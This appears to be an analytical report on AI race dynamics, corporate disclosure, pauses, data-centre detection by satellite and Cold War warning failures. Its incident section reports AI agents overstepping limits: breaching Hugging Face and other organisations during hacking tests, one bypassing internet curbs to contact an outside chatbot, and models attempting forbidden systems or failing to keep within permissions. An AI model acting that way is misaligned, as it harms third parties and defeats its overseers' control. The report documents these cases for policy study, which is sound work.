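How fast Anthropic is moving matters for its own rules. In the Mythos Preview card, the company describes a threshold for AI that speeds up research enough to compress two years of progress into one, and it said in April that the model had not crossed it. After reading METR's report, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed, according to thezvi. The answer depends on how much of the speedup is attributed to AI. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra speed, AI alone makes Anthropic about 1.8 times as fast, just short of double. The estimates are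 uncertain enough that both readings are defensible, and the public can do little to check them.

Anthropic used its right to remove confidential information from the report. METR says the company cut most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic said the details could speed up other AI developers. This is the most direct evidence for the claim that a leading company discloses less because it has more worth copying.

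But Anthropic also invited METR to review it, and let METR publish a conclusion that many readers found frightening. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam complains that Anthropic has released less detailed data about how its staff use AI than OpenAI, another leading company. The METR review came as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, in what could be the largest such sale ever, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The planned sale gave Anthropic reasons unrelated to war both to look trustworthy to investors and to keep its methods from competitors.

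Even so, a rival government now knows that American companies keep their best models in-house for months before releasing them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer lag between building a system and deploying it makes secret racing more tempting, so this lag could undermine restraint even if nobody is cheating.

### When AI agents reached other people's computers

Companies test how well AI agents (models that can act on a computer by themselves) can hack by letting them attack practice targets. In 2026, several agents reached real targets.

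| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When outsiders knew | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 16 | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests | From April | By July 30 | July 30 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents probe American government websites | Summer | By September 25 | By September 25 | OpenAI |
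| An OpenAI agent in training contacts an outside chatbot | September 20 | By September 25 | By September 25 | OpenAI |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage of it. The other dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), AP, and the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). "By" marks the latest possible date, since a company must have known about an incident when it announced it.

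When Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked, OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were probably responsible. It worked that out four days later, so it could not have warned anybody in the meantime. A rule requiring prompt disclosure would not address the danger of a company losing track of its agents, which is separate from the usual worry that a company will hide an accident it knows about.

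Up to four months passed between the earliest breach and Anthropic's announcement. The dates don't show how much of that time Anthropic was unaware, so the delay could reflect late detection or late disclosure. OpenAI disclosed the September incident within five days. It may have learned from what happened in July, or the press, politicians and competitors may have been watching so closely that it expected the news to come out anyway.

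The table includes no laggards, so these four cases can't show that leaders disclose accidents more slowly than laggards do. The companies with the strongest agents are the most likely to have this kind of accident, and are often the first to encounter a new kind of failure. An incident at a weaker developer might have done less damage, or might still be secret. Outsiders can also check more after some incidents than others. METR's *Featured Research* includes an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack, dated August 26, about six weeks after the attack.

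OpenAI says that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. If so, its own tests were less well protected than the products it sold to customers. OpenAI later gave GPT-5.6 Sol a simulated version of the same kind of test, without those safeguards, and the model tried to get into forbidden systems in 56 percent of runs. Astra never did, but OpenAI designed and ran both tests.

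Nobody has reported that any of these incidents caused a crisis between governments. The agents that probed American government websites belonged to an American company, which could explain itself to officials in its own country. If they had probed Chinese military networks, the Chinese government would have had to decide whether the probing was an accident or an American attack, perhaps before the company knew about it. Development risk could then lead to inadvertent escalation without anyone making a threat.

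### Does Anthropic need a lead before it will pause?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its set of voluntary rules for managing the worst risks of AI. In earlier versions, the company promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in the version that took effect on February 24, 2026, the same day its staff got Mythos Preview. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

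Anthropic's policy follows the rival claim. The company accepts that stopping would set it back, and it will stop only when it has a large enough lead.

The policy could still produce very little caution. Suppose three companies have AI models within a month of one another and all adopt the same rule. None has a significant lead, so none has to pause, however dangerous the models are. The rule would restrain the companies least when the race was closest, which is when Emery-Xu and colleagues' model with public information predicts the most danger.

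A company also has to judge its own lead, and its rivals' unreleased models make this difficult. Anthropic can test the models OpenAI has released but not the ones it keeps internal. If Anthropic assumes that OpenAI has a better unreleased model, it can conclude that it has no lead and continue development, and OpenAI can reason the same way about Anthropic. Secrecy about unreleased models would then directly increase development risk, even if both companies acted in good faith.

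The new policy added some openness by committing Anthropic to regular reports on the overall risk from all its models. Anthropic used to concentrate on whether each model had crossed a threshold. The company therefore relaxed its rule on stopping while strengthening its rule on reporting, which doesn't fit the idea that leaders simply become more reckless and more secretive together.

Anthropic says in a footnote to the Mythos Preview card that its decision to withhold the model did not come from the policy's requirements. The company was more careful than its rules required, which speaks well of its judgement, but it could also have released the model without breaking any of them. In the same card, Anthropic called the industry's rapid progress towards superhuman systems alarming, but it continued to develop its next models.

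In an essay of September 12, Dario Amodei asked the whole AI industry to slow down. METR was in the middle of its study at the time, and found that his company, Anthropic, was moving at about double its old speed. Asking for a slowdown while moving faster is consistent with Anthropic's February policy, because the slowdown would include its competitors. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

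### Pauses, mostly after something went wrong

OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It kept its largest run on hold until August 28, by which time it had stricter security rules, and was still holding back some smaller experiments at the start of September. Later that month, after the agent in training contacted the outside chatbot, OpenAI announced a much broader pause that covered all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in its new safeguards.

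On September 28, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was allowed to do. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had described the model's predecessor as the company's most aligned model so far.

These are real sacrifices for a company in a close race. If the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are about four months behind, a two-week pause gives up roughly an eighth of that lead. OpenAI's lead over its American competitors was certainly shorter than four months, if it had one at all. A company that cared only about staying ahead would not have shelved a finished model.

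Other companies paused too. Anthropic wrote on August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Few people thought Meta was leading at the time, so a company doesn't seem to need a lead to delay a release.

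Nearly all of these pauses came after an accident or a bad test result. The clearest exception is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back before anyone outside the company had misused it. Despite its first pause, OpenAI released Astra less than two months after the attack. The companies seem able to slow down for weeks when they find a particular fault, but these pauses don't show that they would use a long lead to look for faults.

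Outside testers may be getting less time with models before release, but the evidence is limited. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists how long OpenAI gave them. METR had three weeks with GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. SecureBio and METR test for different things, so their figures aren't comparable, and METR's two figures are too few to show a trend.

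### Position in the race, or exposure?

Everything Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026 could be a result of their lead. Their models were the most capable, so they had the most dangerous functions to restrict, the most secrets to protect and the most serious accidents. But any company would have some of the same reasons to act, because it can be sued, lose customers or frighten investors.

The limits on hacking functions fit both explanations. A company that sold a tool for breaking into hospitals would face lawsuits and public anger whatever its rank in the race. Anthropic and OpenAI compete fiercely, yet each restricted access once its model became good enough at finding unknown flaws. This suggests that capability matters more than rank, as it seems to have when governments chose which weapons to reveal.

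Legal duties explain some of what leading AI companies publish. Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with regulations, which defines catastrophic risk to include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does a billion dollars of damage. In the transparency index, companies that had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than those that hadn't, but companies that were already open may have been more willing to sign.

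The American government put little pressure on the leading AI companies in the first half of the year. Engadget reported that President Donald Trump had been expected to sign an order for sharing information with critical institutions about flaws found by AI models before the models were released. The signing was postponed at the last minute after objections from Trump and the industry. Scripps News writes that his administration has encouraged the companies to police themselves. Much of what they disclosed was therefore voluntary, as are their later promises to bring in outside evaluators.

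Commercial exposure predicts what a company discloses and what it keeps secret better than its rank does. Customers and investors want evidence that a model is safe, so companies publish long accounts of their tests and even of some failures. They say little about data, computing power or research methods, because competitors want to know how to build the same model. Anthropic's cuts to the METR report suggest that a lead makes those methods more valuable, so leading probably adds to the secrecy that competition would cause anyway.

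The best comparison would be between leading and lagging companies whose models are equally dangerous, and it may soon be possible. Chinese developers usually publish their models for anyone to download, and the evidence so far suggests that these models match the hacking skills of American ones within months. Once a Chinese developer has a model as good as Mythos Preview, it will have to decide whether to publish it. Withholding the model would suggest that the danger of the capability, and the trouble it could bring its makers, can restrain lagging companies as well as leading ones. Publishing it would suggest that lagging companies accept more development risk, though outsiders could then test the model far more freely than they have ever been able to test Anthropic's.

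## Which warning signs can a rival observe?

A country that is behind in military AI wants to know what the leader's systems can do, whether the leader is preparing to attack, and whether it has lost control of a system. An American analyst can use images of a half-built data centre in Inner Mongolia to estimate how much computing power China will have next year. But the analyst can't tell from the building whether China means to use force, or whether a model running inside it has started to misbehave.

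The lead times in this table are rough, and some signs bear on more than one question.

| Sign | What it indicates | How a rival sees it | How early it comes | Ease of hiding or faking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre construction | Capability | Satellites, permits, company announcements | One to two years before the site runs | Hard to hide at large sites; empty halls could serve as decoys |
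| Power use | Capability | Moving fans and vapour in images, electricity records | Once the site is running | Hard to hide at large sites, but the same whatever the chips are doing |
| Chip purchases | Capability | Customs and sales records, court cases, informants | Months before use | Smugglers hide a good deal |
| Publications and hiring | Capability | Journals, job adverts, movements of known experts | Months to years | Easy to stop publishing; easy to exaggerate results |
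| Procurement | Capability, and sometimes planned use | Budgets, tenders, contracts | Months to years before fielding | Secret budgets hide it; boasts inflate it |
| Exercises | Capability, sometimes intent to attack | Satellites, intercepted radio, invited observers | Days to weeks before an attack | Hard to hide, but can disguise a real attack |
| Fielded systems | Capability; intent if they move into position | Satellites, wreckage from battle | Hours to weeks before an attack | Hardware is hard to hide, software easy |
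| Accidents | Loss of control | Victims, network logs, company statements | During or after the event | Easy to hide if nobody outside notices |
| Cyber operations | Capability; possibly intent or loss of control | Traces in the rival's own networks | From years before an attack to none at all | Easy to hide, and the origin is easy to fake |

A rival can see capability early much more easily than signs of an attack or of lost control. Signs of an attack come late and look much like routine activity. Outsiders usually see signs of lost control only after something has gone wrong, and the developer may take weeks or months to explain it.

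### Measuring a data centre from orbit

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers recognise an AI data centre in satellite images. They look for cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. A warehouse or factory rarely has all three. In China the substation is often in its own building, but the cables still come out of it.

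They then work out how large the site is:

1. They identify the type of cooling and count the units and the fans on each.
2. They estimate how much heat each unit can remove from the number and size of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products.
3. They add this up and subtract an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies, which leaves the power that the computers can use.
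4. They infer the type of chip from the owner and the date, and divide the power by what each chip and its share of the server needs.

At a Google building in Omaha, for example, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Its model put the cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its estimate for the Huawei site at Horinger is 170 MW, so that margin would give a range of about 120 to 240 MW.

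The method can also produce large errors. Epoch AI's researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated the building's power at 1.5 gigawatts, which is impossible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious external fans but can hold tens of thousands of chips. Permits help to catch such errors in the United States, but many other countries do not put them online.

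The Horinger site shows how much warning construction can give. Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing to October 2023 and the first working building to June 2025, 20 months later. The researchers knew the building was running because moving fan blades leave smears of colour in satellite images. They also noticed cars parked in front of another building. The later stages went faster, and between May and August 2026 the site's estimated computing power doubled when one more building started up. An observer who had followed the construction would have expected the increase, but one who looked only at the working buildings would have had at most three months' notice.

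Computing power is therefore one of the hardest parts of an AI lead to conceal, which counts against the third link of the worry. Epoch AI's public list covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing power in December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. This figure doesn't measure how much a rival could detect, because Epoch AI mostly looks for large new sites and most of the sites on its list are American. A government with its own satellites and spies could find many more. But Epoch AI warns that obscure sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount.

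### How small does a site have to be?

In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how to enforce an AI treaty, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) worked out what a data centre of each size, measured in H100-equivalents, would look like from above.

| Size | Power | What is visible outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
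| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

A building for 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, just 3 percent of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a cooling tower on this one would stand out. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a program by Joshua Clymer that sorts satellite images. In its sample, it identified every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below that size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. The 10 MW threshold rests on this one small study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

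Less efficient chips make a site easier to find. At Horinger, Huawei's chips need about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, roughly twice Koopmanschap and Barten's figure for Nvidia hardware. A hidden Chinese site of 5,000 H100-equivalents would therefore draw around 10 MW with Huawei chips, but only 5 MW with smuggled Nvidia ones.

Electricity records are similarly limited, because they are more useful for finding large data centres than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough for an intelligence service to check one by one. A 0.1 MW site is harder to pick out because millions of ordinary businesses each use at least as much power. The country being watched also holds the records, so a rival would have to steal them.

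These thresholds assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. If a government does conceal one, Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice, though the upper end would be difficult. Horinger, with 81,000, falls within that range.

An analyst can also count chips instead of buildings. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count, published research has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That number would be a rough but high upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

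Smuggling makes it hard to count a rival's computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and news investigations for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the true total is 660,000. If that is right, over half of the smuggled computing power left no public evidence, enough to fill four sites the size of Horinger.

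### Could a whole project stay secret?

The most detailed estimate of how much computing power China could hide comes from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on the group's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing down research, which depends on the United States and China trusting that neither has a secret project. A reader's comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, a LessWrong post about the proposal, quotes the group's estimate that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power, with 80 percent confidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

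The estimate has several assumptions built into it:

- China starts diverting chips a year before the two countries reach a deal, and does it competently.
- The United States carries out the plan's monitoring policies competently.
- China succeeds if the United States gets no "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. Strong suspicion doesn't count as detection.

This scenario also assumes far more chips than exist today. If 1.5 million H100-equivalents is at most 1.4 percent of the total, the total is at least 107 million, about five times Koopmanschap and Barten's count. The same percentages of today's stock would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000 chips. That range may be too low for the present, because the United States has none of the monitoring that the plan assumes.

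According to the post, the 1.5 million figure doesn't allow for the chance of finding the project later, and members of the team had different intuitions about the whole question. The figure is an informed guess, but it fits fairly well with Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusion that a rival would probably notice a secret project on the scale of the largest public ones, and could miss one the size of a single large data centre.

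A secret project needs money and experts as well as chips, and a rival can look for signs of both. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests tracking spending, since purchases of chips and data-centre parts leave a trail. It also suggests keeping track of the hundreds to thousands of experts who could contribute to frontier AI or chip production. A foreign intelligence service would have reason to investigate if fifty of them stopped publishing and moved to the same remote town.

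Several detection methods that are weak individually can be strong in combination. If satellites, financial records and informants each had a 50 percent chance of exposing a project, and these chances were independent, the project would have a 12.5 percent chance of escaping all three. In practice the chances are unlikely to be independent, because a government that hides its chips in a tunnel and pays for them through front companies has probably tried to guard against informants too.

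### Advances that leave no trace outside

A data centre is visible because it is large, hot and slow to build. Three kinds of advance involve no new building at all.

Software improvements are harder for a rival to observe than new construction. If researchers at Horinger found a way to train the same model with half the computing power, the gain would be like adding another 81,000 H100-equivalents. Building that much capacity would require cranes, cooling towers and another 170 MW of power, while the software improvement could be a few files on a researcher's computer.

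Generous, Cook and Pruet, who work at or with the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, discuss military research in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025). They estimate that AI agents could generate and test a thousand new algorithms for factoring large numbers, a problem central to code-breaking, in a few minutes and for a few hundred dollars. A team of mathematicians might need a year and a million dollars to develop one promising idea. A rival would not detect a secret research programme from spending as small as a few hundred dollars.

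They also think intelligence agencies can no longer judge what a rival might achieve from what American researchers can do themselves, as they could when every country relied on human scientists. Nobody has a theory of what 100,000 AI agents on a supercomputer might discover, so they argue that the United States has to run such agents to find out. When they wrote in November 2025, they knew of no AI breakthrough that had undermined American military superiority. The lack of public reports did little to reassure them, because a country that had made such a breakthrough would keep it secret.

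A sudden stop in publication can be a warning sign. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin urging him to start work on a bomb. The change was noticeable because physicists normally published everything. AI companies already keep their methods from competitors, so a rival would learn much less today if one of them stopped publishing.

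Internal deployment is equally hard to see. During the six weeks when Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally, a foreign analyst watching its data centres would have seen them running as before. A leak from an employee would have been much better evidence of this use than any photograph.

The third kind is a change in how existing chips are used. If Huawei gave a tenth of Horinger's computing power to the Chinese army, the army would get about 8,100 H100-equivalents without any new construction. Ownership gives only a vague hint of military use. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) found that at least 88 of the 856 organisations involved in building China's AI data centres had documented ties to the armed forces, the defence industry or bodies under sanctions, but a construction firm with an army contract may still be building an ordinary data centre. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute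 Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know how China uses its computing power unless providers have to check who their customers are. It is no easier for China to tell how American sites are used, because AI companies rent much of their capacity from others and often keep the arrangements secret.

The difficulty of observing AI progress is a serious problem for any plan that relies on seeing a breakthrough coming. Under one well-known proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that got too close. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal suggests, and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that the proposal's red lines are unclear and that nobody could monitor them. Modern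 War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* lists the difficulty of observation among the main differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Other countries can detect the seismic waves from a nuclear test, but there is no such signal when a model passes some critical level of ability during training.

So the third link holds for software and for the way chips are used, but largely fails for computing power.

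### Is it an attack, an accident or a spy?

A rival is most likely to confuse attacks and accidents in its own computer networks. In February 2024 American agencies warned that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had broken into communications, energy, transport and water companies and been inside some networks for at least five years. The agencies believed the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis. China denied involvement.

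On that reading, Volt Typhoon signaled an intent to attack years in advance. But it was hard to interpret, because spies and saboteurs need the same access, and someone who finds an intruder in a power company's network may be unable to tell which it is. Lohn (2026), testifying before a congressional commission, mentioned Volt Typhoon alongside thefts of American personnel and credit records, which were espionage.

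A third possibility is that AI agents like those that broke into Hugging Face get into a foreign military network. The intrusion would be a sign of lost control, but it would also look like an attack.

Military movements are a better guide to intent. An army that plans to invade has to bring up fuel, ammunition and field hospitals, and doing this as a bluff is expensive. An attack that relied mainly on software would need much less physical preparation. Drones have to be within range of their targets, so they give some warning, but a government could prepare a cyberattack and take over commercial computing power for it without moving any forces or supplies.

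### How much does one sign tell a rival?

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the leader is preparing an attack. It watches for one sign, such as a burst of probing against its command networks, which appears in 80 percent of cases with preparations and 20 percent of cases without. (These numbers are invented.)

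Out of 1,000 such situations, 50 involve preparations, and the sign appears in 40 of them. It also appears in 190 of the 950 situations without preparations. The rival therefore sees the sign 230 times, and preparations are under way in 40 of those cases, or about 17 percent. The sign is absent in the other 770 cases, 10 of which involve preparations, so its absence lowers the estimated probability of preparations from 5 percent to about 1.3 percent.

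Now suppose the leader becomes better at hiding its preparations, and the sign appears in only 40 percent of the cases that involve them. Seeing the sign then raises the rival's estimate to just 9.5 percent, and not seeing it lowers the estimate to 3.8 percent. The rival learns less than before in either case. It would need to see two independent signs of this weaker kind to reach the 17 percent estimate that a single sign used to support.

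The result depends on what exactly the leader hides:

| Situation | Sign appears with preparations | Sign appears without | Estimate if seen | Estimate if not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 80% | 20% | 17% | 1.3% |
| Leader hides preparations | 40% | 20% | 9.5% | 3.8% |
| Leader hides all activity equally | 40% | 10% | 17% | 3.4% |
| More false alarms | 80% | 40% | 9.5% | 1.7% |

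If a leader hides everything equally, perhaps out of habit or to protect trade secrets, its rival sees fewer alarms. Each alarm is as informative as before, but quiet is less reassuring. More false alarms would make each alarm less informative, while quiet would remain almost as reassuring. AI could well expose rivals to more false alarms. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will bring both cheap technical surveillance and a flood of disinformation and noise, making human sources more important.

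On average, the rival is no more afraid in any of these situations. In the original example, it sees the sign 23 percent of the time and ends up at 17 percent, and the rest of the time it ends up at 1.3 percent, for an average of 5 percent. With hidden preparations, the average is still 5 percent. Losing a sign makes the rival more afraid in quiet times and less afraid during alarms. Secrecy makes a rival more afraid overall only if the rival treats the secrecy itself as a sign of bad intentions or makes a mistake in its reasoning, both of which are quite possible.

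### The signs that people had and misread

Historians have found that victims of surprise attacks often had plenty of warning signs. In her 1962 book *Pearl Harbor*, Roberta Wohlstetter studied the Japanese attack of December 1941. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, including a September request that its Honolulu consulate report which ships were in which part of the harbour. In hindsight, the request looks like preparation for an air raid. But at the time, Japan was also asking about ships in other ports, and analysts had many other messages pointing to an attack in Southeast Asia.

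Wohlstetter called the relevant evidence "signals" and everything else "noise". She argued that the Americans missed the signals before Pearl Harbor because there was so much noise around them. On the morning of the attack, a radar station in Hawaii picked up the incoming aircraft almost an hour before the first bombs fell. The officer who took the report assumed they were American bombers due from California.

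In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), Richard Betts blamed intelligence failures more on the people who receive warnings than on those who collect them. Leaders interpret ambiguous evidence through what they already believe, and false alarms lead them to ignore the next warning. In the spring of 1973, Israel called up some of its reserves because it feared an Egyptian attack, but none came. That October, Israeli intelligence saw Egyptian forces gathering along the Suez Canal and took it for an exercise. Analysts were convinced that Egypt would not go to war without better aircraft and missiles, and they changed their minds only hours before the attack.

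An analyst's prior belief can matter a great deal, as the earlier example shows. An analyst who gives an attack a 1 percent chance and sees the 80/20 sign should raise the estimate only to about 4 percent. One who starts at 30 percent should raise it to 63 percent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, yet they could give their governments opposite advice. They agree on what is in the satellite photograph but disagree about the leader's intentions, so better satellites would not settle the argument.

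Betts doubted that any reform could prevent such failures altogether, because a warning system that misses fewer attacks will usually raise more false alarms. In the original example, a rival that put its forces on alert every time it saw the sign would be wrong about five times out of six. The leader would see those alerts and might take them for preparations to attack.

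## What does a weaker rival do when it cannot read the signs?

In 1981 Soviet intelligence officers began watching for signs that the United States was about to launch a surprise nuclear attack. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997) describes this alert and the accompanying programme, called RYaN after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Soviet leaders had a huge nuclear arsenal but feared that American technology would soon make it useless.

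In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles uses the archives of the Soviet Union's allies to explain this fear. The United States was developing the MX and Trident D-5 missiles, which were accurate enough to hit Soviet missiles and command centres before they could respond. In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan also announced research into a missile shield. The missiles might destroy most of the Soviet arsenal and the shield might stop the rest, giving the United States a decisive advantage.

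In July 1981 Yuri Andropov, who ran the KGB, told the head of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, that the Americans wanted enough superiority to declare checkmate without fighting a war. Andropov became Soviet leader in November 1982.

### A list of signs

The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) shows what Soviet and allied officers were supposed to look for.

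| Area | Examples |
|---|---|
| Political | Many official cars parked at the White House; former presidents arriving in Washington; officials all leaving a dinner at once |
| Military | Nuclear bombs leaving storage; missile submarines hurrying out of port; cancelled leave |
| Intelligence | Western embassies in Moscow destroying documents; new travel limits for Soviet diplomats |
| Civil defence | Blood drives in suburbs and rural areas; large museums closing |
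| Economic | Banks moving assets to Switzerland; mass slaughter of livestock |

The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* counts 292 indicators and reports that hundreds of KGB officers worked on the programme. Some indicators, such as bombs leaving storage, would be strong evidence of a planned attack, but others happen all the time for ordinary reasons. If each of the 292 had a 5 percent chance of appearing in a month when nobody was preparing an attack, about 15 would appear in a typical month.

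The KGB made the problem worse by telling its posts abroad to report alarming information even if they doubted it. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said he never believed an attack was coming. He recalled that his colleagues ignored the instructions until they saw that Moscow was serious. In the summer of 1983 they sent reports that he later thought might have added to Moscow's fear.

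An officer who has to pass on every alarming rumour will send much the same report in peacetime as before an attack, so the report should hardly change anyone's mind. It becomes dangerous if readers in Moscow think the officer believed the rumours. They may then ask for more such reports and get them.

The KGB also wanted to use a computer to weigh the evidence. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) reports that an early model used 40,000 military, political and economic factors and calculated that by 1984 Soviet power had fallen to 45 percent of American power. Soviet leaders may have learned more from it about their long-term decline than about any American plan to attack.

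Miles thinks historians have greatly exaggerated the importance of RYaN. A month before the crisis of November 1983, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the Stasi that the central decisions about RYaN had not yet been made. Markus Wolf, who led East Germany's foreign spies, later called it a "burdensome waste of time". Nine months after the crisis, Wolf was still recording talks with the KGB about how to detect preparations for war (*Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*, 1984).

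### The Able Archer exercise

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, a rehearsal of the procedures for moving from conventional to nuclear war. It ended a larger series of exercises in which 19,000 American soldiers flew to Europe on 170 flights under radio silence. NATO ran similar exercises every year, but the National Security Archive (2013) found at least four new components in this one. Some aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

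The *Editorial Note* in a State Department history reprints a memo by Leonard Perroots, then head of intelligence for the American air forces in Europe. According to Perroots, Soviet commanders put their fighter-bombers in East Germany on heightened alert on the evening of November 2. They ordered regiments to arm one squadron each and have it ready within 30 minutes. If the order applied to every regiment, at least 108 aircraft were on alert.

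Perroots learned of this on November 5. When his commander asked whether to raise the readiness of American forces, he advised watching and waiting. In December he learned that the Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland had also gone on alert and prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. He later wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known. Gordievsky had reported that analysts in Moscow expected the West to attack from the level of alert that NATO was simulating.

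The Americans were not reading the signs well either. Soviet air units facing central Europe stopped flying in early November, and the American warning system took about a week to detect the change. Analysts had innocent explanations for the lack of flights, because the period included a weekend and a Soviet holiday on November 7.

### How close was it to war?

In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an outside panel that reviews American intelligence, finished a secret study of the episode. The board read hundreds of documents, held more than 75 interviews with American and British officials, and concluded that the United States might have accidentally put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It also criticised American analysts who had written in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict. The board thought these analysts had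 wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders knew, as Americans did, that the United States wouldn't start a nuclear war.

The government declassified most of the study in 2015, and Miles disputes its conclusion with evidence from the other side:

1. The Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, held an emergency meeting after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that September. At its first meeting after Able Archer, it discussed only domestic matters.
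2. Soviet officers were listening to NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real launch order. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war.
3. The Soviet alert ended on November 9, the day the exercise moved on to the simulated use of nuclear weapons. Leaders who feared a disguised attack would hardly have relaxed then.
4. Nearly all the claims of panic in Moscow go back to Gordievsky, who didn't know about the military alert.

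Miles's evidence has weaknesses too. Much of it comes from former Soviet officials who spoke years later and had some reason to deny that they had panicked, and the KGB's archives are still closed. Sources also disagree about the dates. Perroots remembered the exercise starting on November 3, but Miles says the nuclear scenario ran from November 7 to 11. Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017) rejects a third version, November 2 to 11. If Miles is right, the alert began several days before the part of the exercise that supposedly caused it, although the larger series of exercises was already under way.

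Miles has the better evidence on what the top leaders thought, since a Politburo that expected a nuclear attack would surely have discussed it. But some Soviet air units did prepare nuclear weapons, whatever their leaders believed. If Perroots had recommended an alert, Soviet officers would have seen real American preparations during an exercise that simulated them. American intelligence staff who replied to his memo in 1989 didn't think he had raised any new strategic issue, but they recognised his concern that another officer in his position might recommend an alert, with serious consequences.

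The episode somewhat supports the idea that rivals become dangerous when they can't read the signs. The Soviet Union trailed in technology, but it had a spy inside NATO and could listen to its communications, which probably helped keep Soviet leaders calm. A weaker rival without such sources might have reacted more strongly to the same exercise.

### Fighting now to avoid being weak later

In January 1984 Jack Matlock, a White House adviser on the Soviet Union, wrote that Soviet leaders were not overly nervous about a war in the near future but were much more nervous about the next five to ten years, when the balance of military power might shift decisively.

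A government that thinks it is about to be attacked may strike first, which is called a pre-emptive attack. If it instead expects to become much weaker than its rival, it may launch a preventive attack while it still has a chance of winning, even if the rival has no plans for war.

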